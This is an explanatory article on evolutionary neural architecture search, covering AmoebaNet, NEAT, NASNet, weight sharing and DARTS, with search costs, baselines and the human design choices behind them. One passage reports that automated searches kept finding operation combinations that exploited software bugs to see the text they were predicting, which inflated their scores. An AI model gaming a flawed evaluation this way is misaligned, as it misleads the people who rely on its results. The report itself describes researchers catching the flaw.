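# Evolutionary search for neural architectures and learning algorithms: costs, gains and what they show about AI improving AI

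## What is evolutionary search, and why does it matter to the question of AI improving AI?

Evolutionary search is a way of improving a design by trial and selection. A computer program keeps a collection of candidate designs, scores each one on some task, makes altered copies of those that score well, discards others, and repeats. The method is modeled on Darwinian evolution, and engineers have used it on many kinds of problems since the 1970s. Since 2017, researchers at Google and elsewhere have applied it on a large scale to artificial intelligence itself, searching for better neural network layouts, better rules for how networks learn, and, in a 2020 project called AutoML-Zero, whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations.

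In each case a computer improves an AI system without any theory of why one version works better than another. To judge whether AI could come to improve itself, it helps to know how far this kind of improvement can go and how much of it comes from the people who set up the search.

### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the activation function were a straight line, the network could compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it had.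 An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label, such as cat, truck or ship.

The weights start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. Training fixes that. The training program runs the network on examples with known answers and computes a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A procedure called backpropagation then works backward through the layers to find the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

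new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. An *optimizer* is a rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The line above is the simplest optimizer. Adam, a popular alternative, also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately.

A network can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so developers hold some examples back as *validation data* and compare networks by their accuracy on those. This accuracy becomes a less reliable measure as more networks are compared, because someone who tries thousands and keeps the best will partly be picking the luckiest. Careful researchers therefore also keep a final test set, which they don't use to choose the network.

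Gradient descent works on weights because a weight can change by a tiny amount. A network's *architecture*, its layout of operations and connections, mostly changes in jumps, because a layer is either there or it isn't. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, explains that evolutionary methods suit the problem because nobody can directly compute a gradient for a network's design. For years people designed architectures by hand. Much of the work fell to graduate students trying variations on a hunch, a practice jokingly called "graduate student descent" in the field, according to another chapter of the book, *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*.

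### The parts of an automated search

Neural architecture search (NAS) replaces the students with a program. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides any such program into three parts. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the program can express. People define it, for instance by deciding that a candidate may have up to twelve layers, each of one of five types. The *search method* picks which candidates to try. The *evaluation* gives each candidate a score, most simply by training it and measuring its accuracy on validation data.

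A later survey, by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, states the goal in one expression. Among all architectures *a* in the search space, find the one that minimizes

L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) = the weights *w* that minimize L_train(w, a)

Here L_val is the loss on validation data and L_train is the loss on training data. The inner optimization is ordinary training by gradient descent, and the outer one chooses the architecture. Scoring a candidate exactly requires training it to completion, which is why the early searches took so much compute.

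Common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10^20 architectures, according to White and colleagues. Both surveys describe the same trade-off in designing them. A space built from parts already known to work well is easy to search, but everything in it will resemble existing designs. Using more primitive parts makes unexpected designs possible, but the space takes far longer to explore. Whoever defines the search space has therefore done some of the design work before the program runs.

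### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary outer search starts by training a population of randomly drawn architectures. It chooses parents from this population, favoring the accurate ones, and copies each parent with a change, called a *mutation*, such as adding a layer, removing one, or adding a connection that skips over several. It then trains the children and measures their *fitness*, which usually means validation accuracy. Finally, it adds the children to the population, removes the worst or oldest members, and repeats the process from the choice of parents. Some versions also combine pieces of two parents, which is called *crossover*.

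TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, a classroom exercise from an American high school, shows how evolutionary search works on a toy problem: finding the whole number between 0 and 31 with the largest square. The answer is obviously 31, but the program works only with strings of five binary digits and a score for each string. Coin tosses generate the first four strings. A lottery that gives higher-scoring strings better odds then picks the parents. It picks 11000 twice, 01101 and 10011 once each, and 01000 not at all.

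The companion *Worksheet on a Simulation of a Genetic Algorithm* crosses these parents in pairs. The strings 01101 and 11000 swap their last digit, and 11000 and 10011 swap every digit after the second, which gives four new strings. A second round, using mutation alone, could keep only the best two and add a copy of each with one random digit flipped.

| Stage | String | Number | Score | What happens next |
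|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 01101 | 13 | 169 | parent once |
| | 11000 | 24 | 576 | parent twice |
| | 01000 | 8 | 64 | dropped |
| | 10011 | 19 | 361 | parent once |
| After round one | 01100 | 12 | 144 | dropped |
| | 11001 | 25 | 625 | kept and copied |
| | 11011 | 27 | 729 | kept and copied |
| | 10000 | 16 | 256 | dropped |
| After round two | 11001 | 25 | 625 | |
| | 11011 | 27 | 729 | |
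| | 10001 | 17 | 289 | |
| | 11111 | 31 | 961 | |

The average score rises from 292.5 to 438.5 and then to 651. The two survivors of round one both have a zero in the middle position, so crossing them could not have produced 31. That required a random flip, which had a one in five chance of hitting the right digit. The other flip turned 25 into 17, and the next round would probably remove the result. The program never uses the fact that the strings stand for numbers, or that the leftmost digit is worth the most.

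The same procedure can design neural networks if choices of layer replace the digits and validation accuracy replaces the square. This is *understanding-free search*, meaning improvement by trial and selection without a model of why a change helps. The term describes only the loop. Whoever set up the toy problem understood it well enough to choose five digits, which made the answer possible to find.

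### Baselines, proxies and the cost of a score

The usual way to test whether evolution helped in that example is to compare it with *random search*, which draws candidates independently and returns the best. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) made this comparison using a random-search program that built every model from scratch instead of mutating earlier ones, so nothing learned from one candidate could carry over to another. Evolution doesn't do very well on the toy problem by this test, because its two rounds scored ten strings in all, and ten independent draws from the 32 possibilities would include 31 about 27 percent of the time.

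Random search is harder to beat than it sounds. White and colleagues point out that with a budget of *k* evaluations, it will on average find something in the top 100/*k* percent of the space, so a hundred draws reach roughly the top 1 percent. If nearly everything in the top 1 percent is as good as the best, a cleverer method can improve little on random search. A simpler comparison is the *random sampling baseline*, the average score of randomly drawn candidates with no selection. For the four starting strings above, random sampling gives 292.5 and random search gives 576. A high random sampling baseline is a sign that much of the candidates' performance comes from how people designed the search space.

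Researchers measure the computation a search uses in *GPU-days*. One GPU-day is one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains most neural networks, running for one day. Published figures are best read as orders of magnitude, because newer processors are much faster than old ones and the estimates themselves are rough. For example, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le's 2017 search at Google, which made the field popular, used 800 GPUs. White and colleagues say in their survey that it ran for two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days. Elsken and colleagues say in theirs that it ran for three to four weeks, or 16,800 to 22,400 GPU-days, even though Frank Hutter is an author of both surveys.

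Evaluation takes so much compute that few searches score candidates on the task that matters. They use a *proxy task*, which is smaller and takes less compute. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, often served as a proxy for the much larger ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, according to *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, full training at the time could occupy one GPU for weeks. Researchers therefore also cut training short and assumed that the candidates that did best early would still be best after full training. A proxy can underestimate every candidate and still be useful if it ranks them in the right order. Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the order can change dramatically when the simplified evaluation differs too much from the full one, in which case the search is selecting for the wrong thing.

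### From 1989 to Google

The use of evolutionary search to design neural networks predates most of modern AI. *Designing Neural Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (Miller, Todd and Hegde, 1989) is the earliest case that Elsken and colleagues know of. It used a genetic algorithm to propose architectures and backpropagation to train the weights. Harp, Samad and Guha (1989) described NeuroGENESYS, a prototype that evolved a network's overall layout and connections along with settings of its learning rule. On several small problems, it produced networks significantly better than those in its random starting population. Later attempts to evolve optimizers and learning algorithms therefore have a precedent in this early work.

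Many later researchers evolved the weights too, without using gradients. The best-known result is NEAT, from 2002. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, by Stanley and Miikkulainen, reports that NEAT beat the best fixed-layout method on a hard control problem. NEAT starts with minimal networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. It also sorts the population into species, so that a network with a new part competes mainly against similar networks. A new connection often hurts performance at first because its weight hasn't yet been adjusted, and without this protection, selection would remove it before it could become useful.

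Evolving weights did not scale. Gradient descent works better for networks with millions of weights and plenty of labeled examples. Elsken and colleagues describe how newer projects returned to the 1989 approach, in which evolution chooses the layout and gradient descent sets the weights.

David Ha built a small example of that combination, Backprop NEAT, and published it as a blog post in 2016. Each network had to sort points on a plane into two groups. Its fitness was −E × √(1 + rc), where E is the error after training, c the number of connections and r a constant, which penalized larger networks. One data set had a small circle of points inside a larger one. A human engineer would square the two coordinates, since distance from the center separates the groups. Ha's program received only the raw coordinates, but the networks it evolved often made heavy use of squaring, sine and bell-curve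 functions, which suit a round pattern. However, Ha had included squaring among the functions the program could use, and it is hard to say how much of the discovery that accounts for.

The post caught the attention of Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, and Ha joined the company's Google Brain laboratory, where Zoph was soon leading the architecture search project. The project used reinforcement learning, in which a second network proposes designs and is rewarded for good ones. Almost immediately afterward, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), also at Google, used evolution in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*. They started from trivial networks, applied simple mutations with far more computing power than anyone had used before, and reached accuracies in the range of results published over the previous year. They stress that the process needs no human participation once evolution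 starts, although people choose the search space and the mutations beforehand.

### Complexity, and a possible way around it

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level AI was a long way off because each advance in understanding intelligence reveals more complexity. They called this the complexity brake. According to AI Impacts' premise-by-premise summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they applied it to AI research as well as to the study of the brain. If they are right, AI systems may become too complex for their designers to improve quickly. One reply is that improvement doesn't require understanding. Cannon (2011) argued this in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, using the example of brain scanning, which lets people model and simulate systems they cannot explain. Evolutionary search offers a more direct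 version of this reply, because selection can improve what nobody understands, as it did in nature. Elsken and colleagues acknowledge the lack of understanding when they write that neural architecture search "provides little insights into why specific architectures work well", even though the architectures it found did work.

The reply gains support if a search finds a design that beats the best human one of the same size and with the same training, by a margin that random search in the same space can't match. It gains more support if the search began with primitive operations than if it rearranged blocks that people had spent years perfecting. The gains would also have to hold in large models, well beyond the proxy task, and the computation needed for each further gain would have to stay manageable, since progress will slow if every small step takes ten times the computation of the last.

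The reply loses support if evolutionary search does no better than random search, or if most of the score comes from the search space or from better training recipes. Some successes would be harder to interpret because, in the newest systems, a large language model writes the mutations. That model has learned from a great deal of human code and research, so the results are weaker evidence for what blind selection can do, even if they are stronger evidence that AI can improve AI.

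## How does evolution find a neural architecture?

The best-known evolutionary search for an architecture produced an image classifier named AmoebaNet-A. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, by Esteban Real, Alok Aggarwal, Yanping Huang and Quoc Le of Google Brain, describes it and compares evolution with random search and reinforcement learning. Their program chose the parts left open in a design that other Google researchers had drawn up a year earlier.

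### Cells, combinations and operations

Most image classifiers of the period were convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same few weights can detect an edge or a patch of texture wherever it occurs. The sums form an image-like map, to which later layers apply further convolutions.

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, noticed that the best hand-designed networks repeated the same motifs many times. They therefore designed the overall network by hand, as a stack of modules called cells, and searched only for the layout inside the cells. They called the set of possible layouts the NASNet search space. A *normal cell* outputs feature maps of the same size as its input, and a *reduction cell* halves their width and height.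 All cells of the same type share one layout, but each trains its own weights. Because a cell's layout doesn't depend on the size of the image or the number of cells, researchers can search with small networks on CIFAR-10 and then build a much larger ImageNet network from the same two cell designs.

In the version that the AmoebaNet team used, each cell contains five *combinations*. A combination takes two inputs, applies one operation to each, and adds the results. The first combination can draw only on the outputs of the two preceding cells, while later ones can also use the results of earlier combinations in the same cell. Whatever no other combination uses becomes part of the cell's output. There are eight operations:

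- The identity passes its input on unchanged.
- Separable convolutions, with grids of 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7, filter each map on its own and then mix the maps, which takes fewer weights than an ordinary convolution.
- A dilated 3×3 separable convolution leaves gaps in the grid, so that it covers a wider area with the same number of weights.
- A 1×7 convolution followed by a 7×1 convolution covers a 7×7 area in two strips.
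- Average pooling and max pooling replace each value with the average, or the largest, of the values in a 3×3 area.

Zoph and colleagues had started from thirteen operations, chosen because they were common in published networks. In *Progressive Neural Architecture Search*, Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017) cut the list to these eight by dropping the ones that the earlier reinforcement learning search had never used. The space in which AmoebaNet-A evolved therefore reflected years of published human designs and, it seems, the outcome of another large search.

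### The size of the space

Each combination involves four choices, two inputs and two operations. A cell thus takes 20 choices and an architecture, with its two cells, takes 40. The first combination has two possible sources for each input, the second has three, and so on up to six for the fifth. The number of ways to write down one cell is

(2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)² × 8¹⁰ ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴

The square is there because each combination has two inputs, and the exponent is 10 because each of the five combinations has two operations. Liu and colleagues give the same figure for a single cell. Squaring that figure to account for both cells gives about 3 × 10²⁹.

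That is an upper limit, since many encodings describe the same network. For example, swapping the two halves of a combination changes nothing, because addition gives the same result in either order. A cell with just one combination has 256 encodings but only 136 distinct forms. Liu and colleagues estimate that there are around 10¹² distinct cells with five combinations, which would make about 10²⁴ distinct pairs. An AmoebaNet search trained 20,000 networks, or about one in 5 × 10¹⁹ of those pairs.

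Such a small sample can be enough because the search can improve a good architecture through small changes, without exploring the whole space. A single mutation changes one of the 40 choices. If the combinations keep their order, an encoding has 200 neighbors that differ from it in one choice, 140 with a different operation and 60 with a different input. No two encodings are more than 40 changes apart. A program that has found a good architecture can try a sizable fraction of its neighbors, move to a better one and repeat. This works only if neighbors tend to have similar accuracy. If changing one operation made accuracy completely unpredictable, mutating a copy of a good network would be no better than drawing a new one at random.

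### Aging evolution, step by step

The team's algorithm, which they called regularized evolution at first and later aging evolution, runs as follows.

1. The program trains and scores a population of 100 randomly drawn architectures.
2. It picks 25 members at random and takes the most accurate as the parent. The parent stays in the population.
3. It copies the parent's encoding and applies one mutation.
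4. It trains the child from random weights, measures its accuracy and adds it to the population.
5. It removes the oldest member, however accurate that member is, and returns to step 2.

Hundreds of processors carry out these steps in parallel without waiting for one another, and the search ends when they have trained 20,000 networks.

One of the two main mutations replaces an operation with another from the list of eight. The other reconnects an input to a different source inside the cell or to a different preceding cell. Suppose a combination adds a 3×3 convolution of the last cell's output to an unchanged copy of the output from the cell before that. The first mutation might replace the unchanged copy with max pooling, while the second might apply the convolution to the result of an earlier combination instead. Both mutations are made at random, regardless of their effect on accuracy,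 so only step 2 directs the search.

That step strongly favors accurate networks. A network in the less accurate half of the population can become a parent only if all 25 picks come from that half, which has a chance below one in 30 million. The most accurate network appears in roughly a quarter of the samples and becomes the parent each time. If it remains the most accurate for the 100 rounds it spends in the population, it will have twenty-odd children.

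### Why the program removes the oldest network

The program removes the oldest member even if it is the best, but it keeps a record of every network it has trained, so the researchers can still choose a removed one at the end. It removes members by age because accuracy scores depend partly on luck. Training the same architecture twice from different random weights produces networks with different accuracies. The AmoebaNet team put the typical spread at about one percentage point. If the luck follows a bell curve of that width, the luckiest of 20,000 scores will be about four points too high.

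An architecture A might average 90 percent accuracy over many training runs and an architecture B 91 percent, but one run of A happens to score 93 percent. If the program always removes inaccurate members, this network may never leave the population. It beats B in every sample that contains both, and it keeps producing children that mostly score around 90 percent. With aging evolution, the network leaves after 100 rounds, and its design can last only through its descendants. They inherit 39 of its 40 choices but none of its weights, so they don't inherit its lucky score. Over the generations, B's descendants will tend to outscore A's. To stay in the population, a design has to do well repeatedly when trained from scratch.

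*Regularized Evolution* presents this explanation as a conjecture and supports it with a test that involves no neural networks. The candidates were strings of zeros and ones, and a string's score was its fraction of zeros plus some random noise. For short strings, removing the oldest candidate and removing the worst worked about equally well. As the strings got longer and the problem harder, removing the oldest worked better. The result is informative because the problem has a single best answer and no dead ends, so noise was the only difficulty.

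With real networks, the benefit is clear but the reason is less so. The team compared the two rules on five combinations of data set and search space. Removing the oldest network gave significantly higher accuracy in four of them, and in the fifth the runs were very short. Removing networks with lucky scores may be only part of the reason. In their 2017 experiment, Real and colleagues described how a network can permanently take over a tiny population if any one mutation makes it worse, even when two mutations in a row would improve it. Aging would remove that network even if its score wasn't lucky.

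### Evolution against reinforcement learning and random search

Reinforcement learning had already found a record-setting network, NASNet-A, in the same kind of search space. In that method, a network called the controller proposes designs one choice at a time, and each design's score shifts the controller toward the choices that accurate designs contained. Evolution has no controller, and only the population holds what it has learned.

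Nobody could tell from published scores which method was better, because each study used its own search space, training techniques and hardware. The AmoebaNet team ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the same space, on the same hardware, with the same code for building, training and scoring the networks. They ran each method five times, with 20,000 networks per run, and each run took about a week on 450 GPUs. The team tuned the learning rate of the reinforcement learning method thoroughly but had the resources to try only a handful of settings for evolution. They kept the test accuracies hidden from both themselves and the programs until they plotted the results.

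Evolution and reinforcement learning ended with equal accuracy, and both did significantly better than random search. Evolution improved faster early on, which matters to anyone who can't run a search to the end. Reinforcement learning took roughly twice as long to reach half of the final accuracy, although *Regularized Evolution* cautions that this ratio depends heavily on how one measures speed. In smaller experiments on gray-scale images, evolution was ahead in all five settings after 5,000 networks.

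The evolved networks also needed less arithmetic than those from reinforcement learning. The team suspected, but did not test, that this was a side effect of running the search in parallel, since a network that trains quickly joins the population sooner and so can become a parent sooner. If so, the search was selecting for speed even though the fitness score did not include it.

Random search used the same space and the same training but scored lower, so selection and inheritance did contribute something, though probably only modestly. Zoph and colleagues had earlier compared reinforcement learning with random search in the NASNet space, and the best network from reinforcement learning led by a little over one percentage point. They concluded that random search is hard to beat in a well-constructed space. Later work has strengthened that conclusion. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*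 (2026), for example, aging evolution and random search won three tasks each in another carefully prepared space.

### How good was AmoebaNet-A?

The networks in the search phase were small and briefly trained. To test the best designs, the researchers stacked more cells, widened the layers and trained the resulting networks for much longer. The table compares AmoebaNet-A with its closest rivals. Liu and colleagues' program, which found PNASNet-5, starts with cells containing one combination and extends them step by step, using a trained predictor to choose which larger cells to train. *Parameters* are a network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights.

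| Network | Method of design | CIFAR-10 error | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-A | Aging evolution | 3.34% | 3.2 million | 82.8% | 86.7 million |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 3.41% | 3.3 million | 82.7% | 88.9 million |
| PNASNet-5 | Step-by-step search with a predictor | 3.41% | 3.2 million | 82.9% | 86.1 million |
| DenseNet-BC | By hand | 3.46% | 25.6 million | | |
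| Squeeze-Excite-Net | By hand | | | 82.7% | 145.8 million |

The three searched networks are practically tied. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the difference between 3.34 and 3.41 percent error is seven images, and the margin of error on AmoebaNet-A's figure is about six. On ImageNet, PNASNet-5 is slightly ahead. Changes in training mattered far more than the choice of search method. When Zoph and colleagues trained NASNet-A on images with random patches blanked out (cutout), its error fell from 3.41 to 2.65 percent, a drop more than ten times the gap between NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A.

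The comparison with hand-designed networks is more favorable to search. AmoebaNet-A made slightly fewer errors than DenseNet-BC with an eighth of the parameters, and it matched Squeeze-Excite-Net on ImageNet with about 55 percent of the arithmetic per image. Some of this advantage may come from the training method. For their NASNets, Zoph and colleagues had invented a technique that switches off random paths inside the cells, increasingly often as training goes on, and found that it significantly improved final accuracy. The AmoebaNet team followed the NASNet procedure as closely as they could.

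An enlarged AmoebaNet-A with 469 million parameters reached the highest ImageNet score, 83.9 percent. It used the same two cells that evolution had found, and people gained the extra 1.1 points by making the network more than five times as big.

Adding more operations to the search did not clearly help. The team ran another search with 19 operations instead of eight, which produced AmoebaNet-B. With 2.8 million parameters, AmoebaNet-B had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.37 percent. AmoebaNet-A had an error of 3.40 percent with 2.6 million parameters and 3.34 percent with 3.2 million. A large AmoebaNet-B set a CIFAR-10 record of 2.13 percent error, but it had 34.9 million parameters and used cutout.

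### What people decided in advance

Evolution made 40 of the design choices, and people made the rest. They decided that the network would be a stack of two kinds of cell, where the reduction cells would go, and that each cell would have five combinations joined by addition. They chose the eight operations and wrote the training recipe. For each convolution, they fixed the activation function and the normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range. After the search, they decided how many cells to stack and how wide to make the layers. Elsken and colleagues point out that when a search covers only cells, people can easily end up engineering the outer network by hand.

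In *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures*, a post on Google's research blog, Real (2018) explains that the second project aimed to see whether hand design and evolution together could do better than either alone, so the team deliberately supplied sophisticated building blocks and a good starting point. The first 100 architectures had random cells, but an expert had designed the outer network that held them.

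People sometimes intervened after the search too. To make AmoebaNet-D, the team looked at which mutations were still raising accuracy late in an experiment, then applied three such changes to AmoebaNet-B by hand. They also lowered the numerical precision and rewrote the training schedule. The result won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training a network to a set accuracy on ImageNet, at $49.30. The researchers had to notice the trend in the mutations and extend it, which the evolutionary program could not do, but they did not need a theory of why those mutations helped.

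### The looser search of 2017

An experiment Real and colleagues had run a year earlier left much more to evolution. It began with 1,000 identical single-layer networks that had no convolutions and were very poor classifiers. At each step the program picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and made a mutated copy of the other. The eleven possible mutations included inserting or removing a convolution, adding a connection that skips layers, and changing the size of a filter or the learning rate. The researchers chose them to resemble the changes a human designer might try. Only the hardware limited how deep the networks could grow.

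Training so many large networks from scratch would have taken too long, so a child kept its parent's weights wherever they still fitted. One of the eleven mutations left the architecture unchanged and continued the training. When the researchers turned off weight inheritance, accuracy after the same amount of time fell to 92.2 percent.

With inheritance, five runs reached an average of 94.1 percent on the CIFAR-10 test images, and the best network scored 94.6 percent. As a control, the team switched off selection, so the program copied and deleted networks at random. This version reached 87.3 percent. The gap of about seven points is much wider than the one Zoph and colleagues saw in the NASNet space, but it overstates the value of selection because the control did only about one 450th of the arithmetic in the same time on the same hardware. Its networks stayed small, and it spent most of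 its time setting them up. Still, selection appears to have helped much more in this space, where a random candidate is usually bad.

The search also fell well short of the best architectures it could have produced. Its mutations could have led to Wide ResNet 28-10, a hand-designed network with 96.0 percent accuracy, but none of the five runs found anything as good. Populations improved for a while and then settled at designs that no single mutation could easily improve, some of them worse than others. Some evolved networks also stacked convolutions with no activation function in between, which an engineer would probably have merged because they are mathematically equivalent to a single convolution.

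A year later, after the move to cells, the error had fallen from 5.4 to 3.34 percent, with fewer parameters. Real compares the change to building a house with rules that make it impossible to put a wall above the roof. Every candidate in the NASNet space has a sensible overall shape, and the search only has to settle the details. Other things also changed, including the removal rule, the longer final training and the training recipe, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to cells. But NASNet-A and PNASNet-5 reached almost the same error in much the same space without evolution, which suggests that the space and the training accounted for most of the improvement.

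The 2017 search also had expert help. Its mutations inserted convolutions, ReLUs and normalization layers, all important human inventions, and Real likens this to building a house with high-quality bricks. With the move to cells, experts also supplied the network's overall layout.

A narrow search space also excludes some architectures. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) write that narrow search spaces are arguably why automated search did not discover self-attention before people did. Self-attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, and it lets a network weigh every earlier word when it predicts the next. Rearranging the convolutions and pooling operations in a cell would not have produced it.

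Woehrle and colleagues used a version of aging evolution in a much looser space, where the parts are basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Each search tried 1,000 architectures. On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, the networks it found from scratch matched a slightly larger hand-designed transformer. On a harder collection of children's stories they did far worse, with a perplexity of 18.4 against 9.0. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next, so lower is better. All the evolved networks relied on some variant of self-attention, but this is weak evidence that evolution can rediscover it, because the only other way to combine information from different positions in that space was convolution. Early versions of the software also had bugs that let certain unusual combinations of operations see the text they were supposed to predict.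 The researchers learned of these bugs because the search kept finding such combinations, which scored very well.

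## Why did the cost fall from thousands of GPU-days to a few hours?

The cost of an architecture search is roughly a product of two numbers:

total cost = number of candidates × cost of testing each one

The search that produced AmoebaNet-A ran on 450 GPUs for about seven days, or about 3,150 GPU-days (75,600 GPU-hours). It tested 20,000 candidates, at an average of about 3.8 GPU-hours each. Reducing the total requires testing fewer candidates or using less GPU time on each. Salmani Pour Avval, Eskue and colleagues write in *Systematic review on neural architecture search* (2025) that few companies or people had access to the computing power the early searches needed, so reducing that need became the field's main goal.

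### The published costs

Papers by the same researchers give different figures for how much compute the early searches used. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) reports training 12,800 architectures on 800 GPUs but doesn't give the number of days. Zoph and Le later co-wrote two papers that do. The NASNet paper (Zoph and colleagues) gives 28 days, and *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ENAS, a method that needs much less compute, gives 21 to 28. The NASNet search itself took 2,000 GPU-days according to its own paper and 1,350 to 1,800 according to the ENAS paper. A footnote in the NASNet paper also gives its totals in "GPU-hours" instead of GPU-days, which makes them look 24 times smaller than they were.

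Three later projects complete the comparison. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) replaced trial and error with gradient descent. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) trained one large network and used evolution to pick smaller ones out of it. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) used evolution with language models writing the changes. The paper also lists the cost of RZ-NAS, a 2025 method that scores networks without training them.

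| Search | Search method | How it scores a candidate | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | 50 passes through the training data | about 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | Reinforcement learning | 20 passes, small network | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet | Evolution | 25 passes, small network | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning | Shared weights | 0.45 | 2.89% |
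| DARTS | Gradient descent | Shared weights | 4 | 2.76% |
| Once-for-All | Evolution | Shared weights and a predictor | about 52 | |
| RZ-NAS | Language-model proposals | No training | 0.03 | 2.41% |
| EvoTreeNAD | Evolution guided by language models | At most 10.5 minutes of training | 0.63 | 2.05% |

The networks were trained with different recipes, so small differences in their error rates mean little. For example, Zoph and Le's network was trained without cutout, while EvoTreeNAD's best network had 7 million parameters and was trained for 500 passes with stronger techniques of the same kind. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by retraining two of the older networks with the recipe used for their DARTS network. The error was 2.83 percent for NASNet-A and 3.12 percent for AmoebaNet-A, against 2.76 percent for the DARTS network. On this benchmark, a search that used several hundred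 times less GPU time found a network at least as good.

### Smaller networks and shorter training

The first reductions in compute came before weight sharing. If Zoph and Le's search ran for 28 days, it used about 42 GPU-hours per candidate. The NASNet search tested more candidates (20,000) but used only 2.4 GPU-hours on each. It searched for cells instead of whole networks, so it could score them in small networks with less training. GPU-days fell by a factor of eleven, but part of that drop came from newer processors, and Zoph and colleagues estimated that the NASNet procedure was about seven times as efficient as the earlier one.

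AmoebaNet's 3,150 GPU-days include the same shortcuts. During the search, each network trained for 25 epochs, or passes through the training images. The finalists had wider layers and nearly twice as many cells, and they trained for 600 epochs. By a rough calculation, training all 20,000 candidates at that size and for that long would have taken 75 times as much computation, or about a year and a half on the 450 GPUs.

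Short training favors networks that learn quickly, which aren't always the best after full training. Shrinking the networks can also change how they rank. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of removing a convolution, which may do no harm in a large network with redundant layers but hurt a small network that needs every layer. The early teams guarded against such errors by fully retraining a shortlist of the best 250 networks for NASNet and 20 from each experiment for AmoebaNet. With this retraining, a quick test only has to get a good network onto the shortlist.

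Another early way to save computation was to let new networks inherit trained weights from their parents, as Real and colleagues did in their 2017 experiment. A related technique, *network morphism*, came from research on transferring what one network has learned to another. It changes a network's layout without changing what it computes. To widen a layer, for instance, the program can copy a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. The child starts out exactly as accurate as its parent and needs only a little more training. However, the technique works only for networks that the program can reach by such steps from one it has already trained.

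### Weight sharing

Pham and colleagues noticed that earlier searches trained each network for hours, recorded one number, and threw the weights away. Their method, ENAS, instead shares a single set of weights among all candidates, an idea they credit partly to the weight inheritance in Real's evolutionary experiments.

They drew the whole search space as one large network, now usually called a *supernet*, which contains every operation at every position. Each of these operations has its own weights. An architecture is a path through the supernet, and it uses the weights it finds along the way. If two architectures both apply a 3×3 convolution at the same position, they use the same numbers. The search alternates between two phases:

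1. The program goes through the training images once. For each batch of images, the controller (the network that proposes designs) picks an architecture, and gradient descent adjusts only the shared weights that this architecture uses.
2. The program holds the shared weights fixed. The controller proposes architectures, each gets a score on a small batch of validation images, and the scores train the controller.

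At the end, the controller proposes several architectures, and the one with the best score trains from scratch with weights of its own.

On CIFAR-10, these phases alternated 310 times. The second phase typically had 2,000 steps, so if each step scored one architecture, the search produced about 620,000 scores in 11.5 hours on a single GPU, or around 15 per second. That is about 30 times as many scores as in an AmoebaNet run, so the whole saving came from using less compute per score.

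ENAS, which is not evolutionary, found a network with an error of 2.89 percent with cutout, slightly worse than NASNet-A's 2.65 percent. Pham and colleagues attributed the difference to their final step, in which they fully trained only one candidate network, whereas the NASNet team had fully trained many before choosing.

A shared weight is a compromise between all the architectures that use it. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that, as a result, the procedure is not guaranteed to converge and no single architecture can reach its best performance during the search. Training one architecture can also undo what another had learned. Xie and colleagues call this multi-model forgetting and write that later methods reduce it without removing the cause. An architecture may therefore score well because it works well with the shared weights, even if another would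 beat it after separate training.

### DARTS and the two-level objective

DARTS also uses a supernet, but no controller picks paths through it. At each connection, the network runs all the candidate operations at once and blends their outputs:

blended output = Σ p_o × o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α)

Here *o* is an operation such as a convolution or max pooling, *x* is its input, and α_o is an adjustable number for that operation. The formula turns the α values into shares that add up to 100 percent. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 58, 21 and 21 percent. Raising the first α to 2 moves its share to 79 percent. This is called a *continuous relaxation* because the architecture can now change by tiny amounts, as weights do, so gradient descent can adjust it.

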